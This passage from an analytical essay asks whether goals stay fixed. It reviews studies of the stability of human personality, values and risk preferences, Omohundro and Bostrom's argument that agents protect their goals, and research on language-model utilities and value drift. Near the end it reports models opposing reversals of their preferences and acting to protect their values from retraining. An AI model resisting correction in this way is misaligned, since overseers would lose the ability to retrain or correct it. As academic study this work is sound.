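If Rosa were trying to maximise her reward signal and knew how strong it would be, she would accept. A defender of innate reward could answer that she can't consult the true reward when she chooses. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on building learning systems, explains that a planner of this kind judges its plans by a learned estimate of reward, which can differ from the real reward in situations unlike those it learned from. Rosa has never taken the drug, her estimate of lying in bed comes from being ill, and she dreads the thought of leaving her daughter. That would explain her refusal, but the defender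 would be conceding that innate reward has shaped what she wants without being the thing she wants.

The doctor could test whether she refuses from ignorance by giving her the drug for an hour and asking her again once it had worn off. If she still refused, ignorance would not be the reason. A change of mind would be harder to interpret, because she might have discovered what she had wanted all along, or the hour might have given her a new craving.

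On the second answer, Rosa refuses the drug because she wants her daughter to be happy, and taking it would stop her from helping. This is the most natural explanation, and we can test it by supposing that the doctor could guarantee her daughter a happy life. Rosa should then be more willing to accept. If she still refused just as firmly, her goal must have been something else, perhaps to bring her daughter up herself. We would still need to explain how she came to have either goal.

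De Font-Reaulx answers that the drug's pleasure would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a person can discount once she knows how it works. But if Rosa had accepted, he could say that she had misjudged the evidence, or that she really had been pursuing pleasure. To rule something out, he would have to predict something specific, such as that people want a pleasure less when they learn that its source is artificial. But smokers who know exactly what nicotine does to them often still crave it. He could reply that craving follows the signal automatically and that only reflection corrects it. That is plausible, but it weakens the prediction.

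The three answers also disagree about which part of Rosa is fixed:

| What Rosa ultimately pursues | What is fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | The reward function, except where development or injury alters it | Her estimates of what will bring reward |
| Acquired goals | No particular goal, though some may last for life | Her final goals |
| Basic value | Basic value itself | Her estimates of it, including her estimate of what her daughter's happiness is worth |

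None of these accounts guarantees that she will go on loving her daughter. Her love depends on rewards that might stop under the first account. The second is the only one that allows her love to be a final goal, but whether that goal lasts depends on what happens to her later. Under the third, her love is an estimate that further evidence could lower.

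## How stable human preferences prove to be when measured

Psychologists and economists have studied whether preferences last by asking people what they want and asking them again years later. This is a more direct way to approach questions such as whether Rosa will still love her daughter in thirty years, which none of the theories of learning can answer. The researchers' conclusions range from "very stable" to "made up on the spot", partly because they define stability differently and partly because they measure different things.

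### Everyone can change while the ranking stays the same

Suppose four people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 at the age of 25 and again at 65. Here are two ways it could turn out:

| | At 25 | At 65, first outcome | At 65, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

In the first outcome, all four have become more cautious, but Anna is still the boldest and Dev the most timid. The correlation between their scores at 25 and at 65 is the maximum of 1. Psychologists would report perfect *rank-order stability*, meaning that people have kept their positions relative to one another. In the second outcome, the average is the same, but all four have changed and the correlation is −1.

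So we can't tell from the correlation or the average whether Anna still wants what she used to want. We need to know how she has changed and how she ranks her wants. She might come to care less about both wealth and justice and still put justice first. Researchers call the stability of this ranking *profile stability*, and of all these measures it comes closest to tracking a preference.

### Personality and values over the years

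Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, used all of these measures on the same people. In 1960, American high-school students filled in a personality questionnaire about themselves, and 1,795 of them answered a shorter version 50 years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that a student in the top half on a trait had about a 60% chance of being in the top half 50 years later, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

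The average score changed by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards maturity, as people became calmer, tidier and more considerate. On a typical trait, about 40% of people changed by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone. Profile stability was 0.37, but only 0.17 without the part of the profile that most people share.

These are personality traits, though some are close to values. The tidiness scale measures a desire for order, and the "culture" scale measures how much a person appreciates beautiful things. Their corrected correlations were 0.36 and 0.41, somewhat above the average. Impulsiveness had the lowest, at 0.13.

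An even longer study found less stability. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* followed about 170 people for 63 years and found correlations between the early and late ratings too weak to distinguish from zero. But teachers rated the participants as children, using one question per characteristic, while in old age the participants rated themselves or had someone close to them do it. Damian and colleagues point out that this change of rater could explain the result.

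People keep their rank relative to others much better over shorter periods. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, describe stability as highest in middle adulthood and only modest over long intervals. In a 2022 meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and others combined rank-order data from 178,503 people and found that stability increased early in life and levelled off in young adulthood. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, note that studies disagree on whether stability declines in old age, and that the answer may depend on how researchers analyse the data.

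Most long-term research on values uses a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It measures ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, in four broad groups: openness to change, conservation (of order and tradition), self-enhancement and self-transcendence (concern for others). Vecchione has worked on two such studies, one of mid-to-late adolescence with Spagnolo, Daniel and others, and one of early adulthood with Schwartz and others. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on Germans who were 21 on average in 1990 and in their forties by 2016. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* compares two surveys from the pandemic.

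| Study | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues, adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues, aged 20–28 | 4 years, then another 4 | 0.69 on average, then 0.77 |
| *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* | Between successive surveys, 1990–2016 | Conservation: 0.46 at first, 0.72 at the end. Openness to change: 0.55 at first, 0.65 at the end |
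| *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* | Two surveys during the pandemic | 0.71 to 0.78 |

Values thus seem to settle as people grow up, just as personality does. The comparison between the first two rows is imperfect because the adolescents' study divided values more finely, and narrow scales tend to be noisier. The German figures come from a single panel, but its later comparisons include many more people than its first (3,289 compared with 878).

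None of the studies in the table retested people's values after 50 years, so it doesn't show that values are more stable than personality. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that values were nearly as stable as personality traits when both were measured over three years. Even in that short time, people on average became less materialistic and less self-interested, and scored higher on collectivism.

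Comparisons between people of different ages seem to show a larger shift. Older people care more about conservation and self-transcendence, and less about openness to change and self-enhancement. But a woman born in 1940 also grew up under different conditions from a woman born in 1990, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that a single survey can't separate the effect of ageing from that of generation. Only a handful of studies have followed adults' values long enough to do so.

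This evidence suggests that people's values are moderately stable during adulthood. It is much less informative about whether values stay the same across environments. Most people in these studies stayed in the same country, and presumably in similar circumstances, so we can't tell how many would have changed their values if their surroundings had changed.

### Why "heritable" doesn't mean "fixed"

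The correlation after 50 years is low, at 0.23, but earlier researchers had predicted from shorter studies that it would level off at about 0.20. Levelling off above zero suggests that something keeps returning people towards their earlier positions. Damian and colleagues mention two possible causes, genes and people's tendency to seek out the same kinds of roles and surroundings throughout their lives.

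Twin studies try to isolate the contribution of genes. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' scores for risk-taking correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the usual estimate is

heritability = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30

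*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Twin studies generally find that identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in risk-taking and values, so genes probably account for some of the differences in both.

Even a highly heritable preference can be open to change. Heritability depends on the population as well as on the trait. If genetic differences contribute a variance of 1 to some value and differences in upbringing contribute 3, heritability is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If every family started to bring up its children in exactly the same way, the 3 would fall to 0 and heritability would rise to 1, without any change in the children's genes. Bringing them all up in some other way could still have given them other values.

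Desert locusts are another example. In a colony where every locust grew up in a crowd, the remaining differences in how strongly they seek company might be entirely genetic. Yet any of them would have avoided other locusts if it had grown up alone.

Heritability concerns only the differences between people. When Anna and her friends all became two points more cautious, the differences between the four of them stayed the same, so a heritability estimate based on those differences would not have changed. A desire that everyone has to the same degree, such as, perhaps, the desire to relieve a dry throat, has no heritability because there are no differences to explain. So we can't tell from a preference's heritability, high or low, whether the preference is fixed in any of the four senses.

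### 358 ways to measure a taste for risk

Researchers have measured willingness to take risks more thoroughly than any other preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 57 samples from 33 long-running panels, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things such as drinking or gambling. For the rest, they chose between lotteries or played a game for money.

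| Kind of measure | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 |
| Laboratory choices | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 |

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that isn't random error. It roughly equals the correlation between people's scores when they take the same test twice, before their preferences have had time to change.

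An unreliable test can make a constant preference look unstable. Suppose each person's true willingness to take risks never changes and has a variance of 1 across the population. A laboratory game adds random error with a variance of 3, because people get bored, misread the rules or press the wrong key. The total variance is then 4, and only the true part carries over to the next test, so the correlation between two tests is 1/4 = 0.25 even though nobody's preference has changed.

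Reliability also varied by topic, from 0.91 for reports of smoking to only 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. The figure for smoking doesn't necessarily reflect a stable taste for risk, because people may keep smoking out of addiction. Bagaïni and colleagues note that reports of behaviour also reflect opportunity. For example, someone who would like to drive recklessly can't do so without a car.

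Correlations between repeated tests fell substantially as the interval between tests grew. They fell further for self-reports than for laboratory choices, whose correlations were already low at short intervals. Stated willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age and less stable in youth and old age, and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use followed a similar pattern. Laboratory choices showed no clear pattern with age.

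Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates random error from real change. With the error separated out, the three kinds of measure looked much alike, with some real change but also a part that lasted for many years. This is fairly good evidence that laboratory choices look less stable over time than stated willingness mainly because they are noisier.

The same noise affects twin studies. If a laboratory game has a reliability of 0.25, even identical twins with identical preferences would correlate at only 0.25, and an entirely genetic preference would appear mostly environmental.

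### Are preferences made up on the spot?

Noise explains less well why the measures disagree. The average correlation between any two measures was only 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. People who say they love risk are only slightly more likely than others to choose the risky lottery.

One explanation is that people construct a preference when asked, rather than reporting one they already have, and that how they construct it depends on the question. The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. For example, one ticket might give a 90% chance of €10 and another a 10% chance of €80. Many people offered a choice take the first, because they will probably win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket, the same people may want €8 for the first and €12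 for the second.

The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose between the tickets and on the amounts when they price them. Dietrich and List could describe this as a change in which properties motivate a person, while the underlying weighing relation stays constant, but that relation is not a preference between the tickets.

In a 2017 experiment, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin complete six tasks for real money in a single morning, which left little time for their preferences to change. In one task, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing everything from that balloon if it burst. In another, they turned over cards until they chose to stop or found a losing one. Every participant was more cautious with the balloons than someone maximising average winnings would be, but 79% were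 bolder with the cards. Across the six tasks, 88% of participants switched at least once between caution and boldness.

People's positions relative to each other were hardly more consistent, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted models of the decision process to three of the tasks to test whether people were consistent in some deeper way, such as how much more they minded losses than they liked gains. They were not, and only 17% of participants were best described by the same model in all three tasks.

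A defender of stable preferences can blame noise again, and we can estimate how much it would have to explain. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two laboratory tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, would show a correlation of only √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same preference. The observed average is 0.20, which implies a true correlation of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. On these figures, laboratory tasks could be measuring much the same preference, but with a lot of error.

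For stated willingness and reported behaviour, however, √(0.61 × 0.60) is about 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true correlation of only about 0.17. Even after this correction for noise, the correlation is too weak for the two to be measures of a single preference.

The calculation is rough, because it applies average reliabilities to very different measures, and the 0.8 figure is probably too generous. If noise were the main reason for disagreement, more reliable measures should agree better. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement, compared with 11.2% for whether two measures concerned the same area of life and 7.5% for whether they were of the same kind. Pedroni and colleagues also corrected for measurement error and found that the overall pattern barely changed.

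The reliability figures therefore show that a particular measure can miss a preference that lasts for years, but no single taste for risk underlies all 358 measures. A person might still have several lasting preferences, such as a dislike of gambling with her savings and a fondness for steep ski slopes. The construction view is most plausible for unfamiliar games and lotteries, where people have had no reason to form a preference before the experimenter asks. Pedroni and colleagues thought it too early to abandon the idea of a consistent preference for risk, partly because all the correlations between their tasks were positive.

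The economist Charles Plott proposed a middle position, that people have preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. If so, choices in an unfamiliar task should be erratic at first and then settle. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested how practice affected the risky choices of 97 economics students in Bari. The students chose among gambles, spent 24 unpaid rounds rolling dice and recording what they would have won, and then chose again.

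Three of the four ways of asking produced no systematic shift between the first and last choices. The fourth produced a shift towards riskier gambles that was on the edge of statistical significance. But many individual students changed their choices, and changes in opposite directions offset each other in an average, as Anna's and Dev's did. We can't tell from the experiment whether those students had discovered what they wanted, had learned how the task worked or had chosen carelessly both times. Another round of choices would help, since a preference should stay the same once people have discovered it.

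Practice and feedback bear on whether a person's own learning can change their preferences. If Plott is right, learning changes what people choose without changing what they want, much as Clare's reading changed her mind about Mass. If people instead construct their preferences, there may be no existing preference for learning to uncover.

### Measuring preferences every day of a crisis

Researchers used the pandemic to study how a sudden change in the environment affects preferences. For *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) surveyed Dutch adults on almost every day of March 2020 and again on most days of December. Each respondent made 20 decisions about how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The interest rate and the chance that the later payment would arrive both varied. Goossens and Knoef used these decisions to estimate how risk-averse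 and how patient each person was.

People who answered on days when hospital admissions had risen sharply were more cautious and patient. When the daily rise in admissions was 73 percentage points (two standard deviations) higher, the typical rate at which people discounted the future fell from 2.3% to 0.8% a year. Risk aversion rose by 0.087 on a scale where the typical person scored about 1.69. Goossens and Knoef suggest that bad news made people afraid and uncertain, so they took fewer risks and saved more.

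These shifts are small compared with the differences between people. The middle half of the sample ranged from 1.28 to 2.34 in risk aversion, a span about twelve times as wide as the shift. The typical person's risk aversion was also almost the same in March and December (1.687 and 1.688). Goossens and Knoef argue that comparing whole months averages out the daily changes, and they may be right. But the same respondents' answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no relation to hospital admissions.

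A more serious problem is that the survey's daily figures mostly compare people who answered on one day with different people who answered on another. The survey reached 2,020 people in March and only 246 of them again in December. When Goossens and Knoef isolated the changes within individuals, none of the three was statistically significant, although the one for long-term patience came close. They report that the estimated effects within and between people don't differ significantly, but this is weak reassurance, because with so few people measured twice the data could hardly have revealed a difference.

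Other evidence from the pandemic is mixed. According to *COVID‐19 and economic preferences* (2022), taxi drivers in Lima had become more patient nearly a year after the pandemic began, but also *more* willing to take risks, especially those over 50. This study did follow the same drivers from before the pandemic. Living through a year of danger may affect people differently from hearing one day's bad news, or Peruvian taxi drivers may have responded differently from the Dutch public. The Italians' values hardly changed between the two surveys, with the average importance of each of the four groups of values shifting by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

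These studies test whether preferences are the same across environments, which the long-term panels mostly can't do. The Italian and Dutch results are compatible, because a woman who has always valued security to the same degree may well take fewer risks with her money on a frightening day. Her caution would then be a state-dependent preference that varies with fear, as others vary with thirst. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people's caution before the bad news, during it, and after their fear had subsided, and see whether it returned to its original level.

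## Would artificial learning agents have fixed goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. He expects sufficiently intelligent artificial agents to protect theirs in most circumstances. If he is right, such agents could have a final goal that stays the same whatever happens to them, which neither drives nor learning seems to guarantee in animals.

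### Why an agent would protect its goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His standard example is a robot that wants only to play chess. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would resist attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

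Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games. After the change, it would play 500 games of chess and 500 of checkers, and would value them all. But it has to decide before the change, when checkers is worth nothing to it. It therefore compares 1,000 games of chess without the change to 500 with it, and refuses.

More generally, let U be the agent's present utility function and π the plan that maximises its expected value. If someone replaces U with U′, the agent will follow some other plan π′ that maximises U′. No plan does better than π by the standard of U, so

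E[U | π] ≥ E[U | π′]

The agent judges the change by U, so it cannot gain by accepting it and usually expects to lose. Bostrom points out that this reasoning applies only to final goals. The robot should readily give up a favourite opening when it finds a better one.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) listed three. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing the number zero in place of the function. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it doesn't expect to need. Or the agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. Bostrom adds that an agent may change its goals because others care what its goals are. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the goal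 it already has.

Bostrom also considers someone who decides to have a child. She may not like children, but she expects to love this one for its own sake. By the argument above, she should treat that future love as a threat to her present goals. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person, or to experience being a parent. Either could be true, but if defenders of the argument supplied a deeper want every time, it would become untestable, as in Teresa's case.

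### What the argument takes for granted

The inequality takes U as given, so it can explain why an agent keeps a goal but not how it got that goal. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in 2022, while granting that a mind would protect its goal if that goal was fixed and governed everything it did. People are the only general intelligence we know of, and no such goal seems to govern us. We are often unsure what is right, and other people can persuade us. An artificial mind might also be unsure and open to persuasion.

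Omohundro's talk offers an explanation of where a consistent goal could come from. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could spend all her money travelling in circles without improving her situation by her own standards. Competitors have an incentive to exploit such inconsistencies. Omohundro expects an AI that can examine and rewrite itself to remove even those that nobody has exploited yet, and so to end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

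This process would make an agent's preferences consistent at any one time, but it would not obviously keep them the same from month to month. Suppose an agent prefers New York in May and pays $1 to move there from Memphis, then prefers Memphis in June and pays $1 to move back. It is $2 poorer and back where it started, but it lived each month in the city it preferred at the time. We can call the $2 a waste only by some standard that applies in both months, and whether the agent has such a standard is what is in dispute.

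The human case is also limited evidence because it is a single example. One participant in the debate argued that human moral reasoning depends on evolved social instincts for following norms and for resisting them. An AI without those instincts might never notice that its values fitted a new situation badly, and so might never revise them.

Quintin Pope thinks that revision is likely in any learner with several values. He imagines a person whose only values are not stealing, not killing and being nice, and who has to choose between charities. None of these values settles the choice, so she considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness. It helps her choose a charity but conflicts with her older values in other situations, so she can limit it, amend it or reject it. If she adopts an amended version, she gains a new value that fits her old ones and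 fills a gap they left. The chess robot instead keeps its goal fixed, because that single goal already covers every situation.

### Would changeable values fix themselves?

A later argument on the same forum, LessWrong, goes further and concludes that capable agents would not come to have fixed goals at all:

1. Nobody knows how to write a sophisticated intelligent system by hand. Such systems come from a search process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, that keeps whatever has worked.
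2. A system produced in this way acquires many values that influence its decisions more in some contexts than in others (a generalisation of shard theory), and not one immutable goal.
3. A system with many such values would not choose to replace them with one immutable goal, because it would lose most of what it cares about.
4. So neither the original search nor later self-modification leads to an immutable goal.

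The third premise is intuitive. You would probably refuse a pill that made you maximise one fixed quantity for the rest of your life.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gave the main reason to doubt that artificial agents' goals would keep shifting. He argued, in reply to nostalgebraist, that an agent whose goals shift has reason to stabilise them. Suppose a woman cares about her daughter, music and fairness, and expects to care about none of them in twenty years. By her present values that is a bad outcome, so she should want to prevent it. The answer to Bensinger is that pursuing any one measure single-mindedly serves most values badly.

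Both points can be right, because they concern different choices. Suppose the woman scores three futures from 0 to 100 by her present values:

| Her options | Score |
|---|---|
| Let her values drift | 60 |
| Preserve all her present values in full | 90 |
| Pursue one measure, such as her daughter's income | 20 |

She should take the second option if she can get it and refuse the third. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a fixed goal could include everything that such an agent now cares about. If any attempt to write down her values left out so much that the second option scored only 50, she would do better to let them drift. The score for drifting is also open to dispute, because she may regard most of the changes as improvements if she expects them to come through experience and reflection, as Pope describes.

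The argument also treats having fixed values as the same thing as having one goal. Its target is behaviour that approximately maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Restricting the function to states of the world is sensible, because a function that could also depend on context would fit any behaviour. But the man in the earlier example has a friendship shard with more influence when he walks past his friend's street than when he takes the bus. If the outcomes are otherwise the same, no utility function over states of the world fits his disposition, yet it could stay exactly the same for fifty years. So even if no agent would choose a single goal, an agent might still choose to fix the values it has, including the way they depend on context.

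An agent may also end up with a single goal without choosing one. A commenter suggested that if some parts of a mind happened to cooperate, they would achieve their purpose more efficiently than the rest and gradually take over. The argument's author replied that no fixed group of parts is in charge, since their influence varies with context. Pope, who defends changeable values, still thinks that sufficiently intelligent parts would agree on a compromise that made the whole mind act as though it had a utility function.

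In a survey that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reported in 2023, experts tended to rate more intelligent entities as less coherent, with a single ant near one extreme and humans near the other. Such opinions about existing minds don't settle whether artificial learning agents would have fixed goals. An ant may seem coherent only because its behaviour is simple. If someone moved it away from its nest, we might find that it had only been following routines that usually promoted the queen's welfare, rather than pursuing her welfare as a goal.

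### What each process fixes

Using humans as evidence about an AI's goals means assuming that training the AI resembles whatever produced human values. Natural selection and learning both produced those values, and they leave different things fixed.

A neural network contains a large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

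new w = old w − α × (slope of the error with respect to w)

As before, α is the learning rate. Training repeats this step many times.

| Process | What it changes | What guides the changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genes in a population | How many offspring their carriers leave | Not while the population survives |
| Lifetime learning | The connections in one brain | Rewards and errors of prediction | At death |
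| Gradient descent | The weights of one network | A measure of error or reward that developers chose | When the developers stop |

Natural selection can influence what a person values only indirectly, by building drives and ways of learning. Pope concludes that human values are two steps removed from fitness, since drives differ from fitness and values differ from what the drives reward. Gradient descent is more like learning in a brain, because it adjusts the same weights that produce the network's choices. Pope guesses that AI systems will end up somewhat closer to their reward functions than people are to their drives. Even if he is right, a system could be close to its reward function without having it as a goal.

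The last column matters more for whether goals are fixed. A person's reward function is part of them, so hunger, pain and company keep shaping what they want. Developers usually leave a network's weights unchanged after training until they decide to train it again. They usually release a *language model*, a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, in this way. The same text then gives the same probabilities for what comes next, a kind of constancy no animal has.

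When a model's weights are fixed, its mapping from texts to behaviour stays constant, much like a reaction norm. With the same weights, the model could pursue one goal after reading one text and the opposite goal after reading another. To find out whether a model has fixed values, researchers have to change the text or the weights and see which values persist.

### Does one ranking fit a model's choices?

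Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would account for each model's answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that a model chooses A over B with probability

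P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The larger the model, the better one such function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads formed a cycle, like the traveller's preferences over Memphis, New York and Chicago. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

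The rankings also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues varied how they asked the questions, at least in the two models they tested for this, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The utilities remained highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options or put long records of software work before the questions. However, these utilities are averages over many answers, and an average can be steadier than the individual answers. For example, a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent if it is asked about the options in both orders.

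*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) distinguishes AI models' individual choices from their priorities among attributes, such as age and drinking habits. Changing the order of the cases or swapping the descriptions of two patients sometimes led models to give the kidney to a different patient, but with few exceptions their priorities showed no clear change. Dietrich and List's model also has a lasting ranking of properties beneath choices that vary.

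Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) disagree that one ranking is enough to predict a language model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven models to choose between every pair from a set of 50 items, with four wordings and in both orders. In one task, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

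Such a cycle could arise from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random for each choice: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Voters with these three rankings would produce the same cycle. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb rankings from the many people whose writing and judgements were used to train them.

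To show that random error can't explain the inconsistencies, they tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models violated this condition by more than chance could explain, even when wording and order stayed the same.

This test rules out one ranking only if every outcome is equally noisy, which Mazeika and colleagues do not assume. Let A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula gives

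- A over B: Φ(1/1) = 84%
- B over C: Φ(1/3) = 63%
- A over C: Φ(2/3) = 75%

One ranking produces all three figures, even though 75% is less than 84%. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is better evidence because no averages and variances in this formula could produce it.

Chawla and colleagues next estimated how many rankings each model's choices require. A score of 1 means that a single ranking does all the work, and a score of 2 that two do equal work:

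| | Whom to sacrifice | Which joke is funnier | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 (unreliable fit) | 4.86 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – |

The last column makes it hard to read these rankings as values. Accounting for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took almost five rankings, though the model presumably had no preference among the answers. Several rankings may therefore reflect several rough ways of guessing. The figure for people is based on the pooled answers of many people, so it doesn't show how many rankings one person uses.

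The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. A ranking can predict most choices even if the rest are systematically inconsistent. It is also easier to rank a kayak against an asteroid strike than one stranger's life against another's, and the two sets of results came from different models.

Language models can also be inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, she should pay $10 to exchange the vase for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgements against relations like this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements.

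### Does the ranking motivate anything?

A ranking that fits a model's answers might not influence what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a utility function to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. It correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

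They then set the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which was which:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
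| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. If a person ranked one cause far above another but worked equally hard for both, we would doubt either her ranking or her belief that the work would make a difference.

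The models may have had that second doubt, since the sponsor was imaginary. But the harmful outcomes were imaginary too, and they did make the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the models may have been showing a learned reluctance to help with harm. The rankings may also guide other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work.

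So a utility function can fit a model's choices very well without describing a value. Stigler and Becker's critics made a similar objection about people, but it is much easier to test experimentally in models.

### What further training changes

Developers usually train a language model first on a vast amount of text and then in at least two further stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one a judge preferred. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through these stages. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

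Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. When Llama-3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

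Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation with a standard dataset then changed little, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. SimPO, one of the three methods they tried, raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, which is more than Alpaca had changed support on immigration. The other two methods changed support on immigration by 11 and 2 points.

They also explain why the changes were not larger. In the standard dataset, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance, so training on them did little to shift the models' own stances. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the stances differed, preference optimisation did reshape the models' values. Similarly, the slightly sweet supplement in Ghana left children's tastes unchanged, but it may have been too weak an intervention to show whether they could change.

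Training on a narrow kind of question can have wider effects. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 forced choices, using the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly as targets. Another language model simulated six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to scenarios outside the training set. The weights that produce one choice also produce many others, so a developer can't count on changing one preference without affecting the rest. But if Zhou and Ackerman are right, changing a model's answers to a questionnaire doesn't guarantee that its behavior will change.

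Mazeika and colleagues also in effect tested the goal-preservation argument by asking models to rank futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, though the models may simply have learned from human writing that people dislike others tampering with their values. Other researchers have reported experiments in which models acted to protect their existing values from retraining.

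### Goals in a long task

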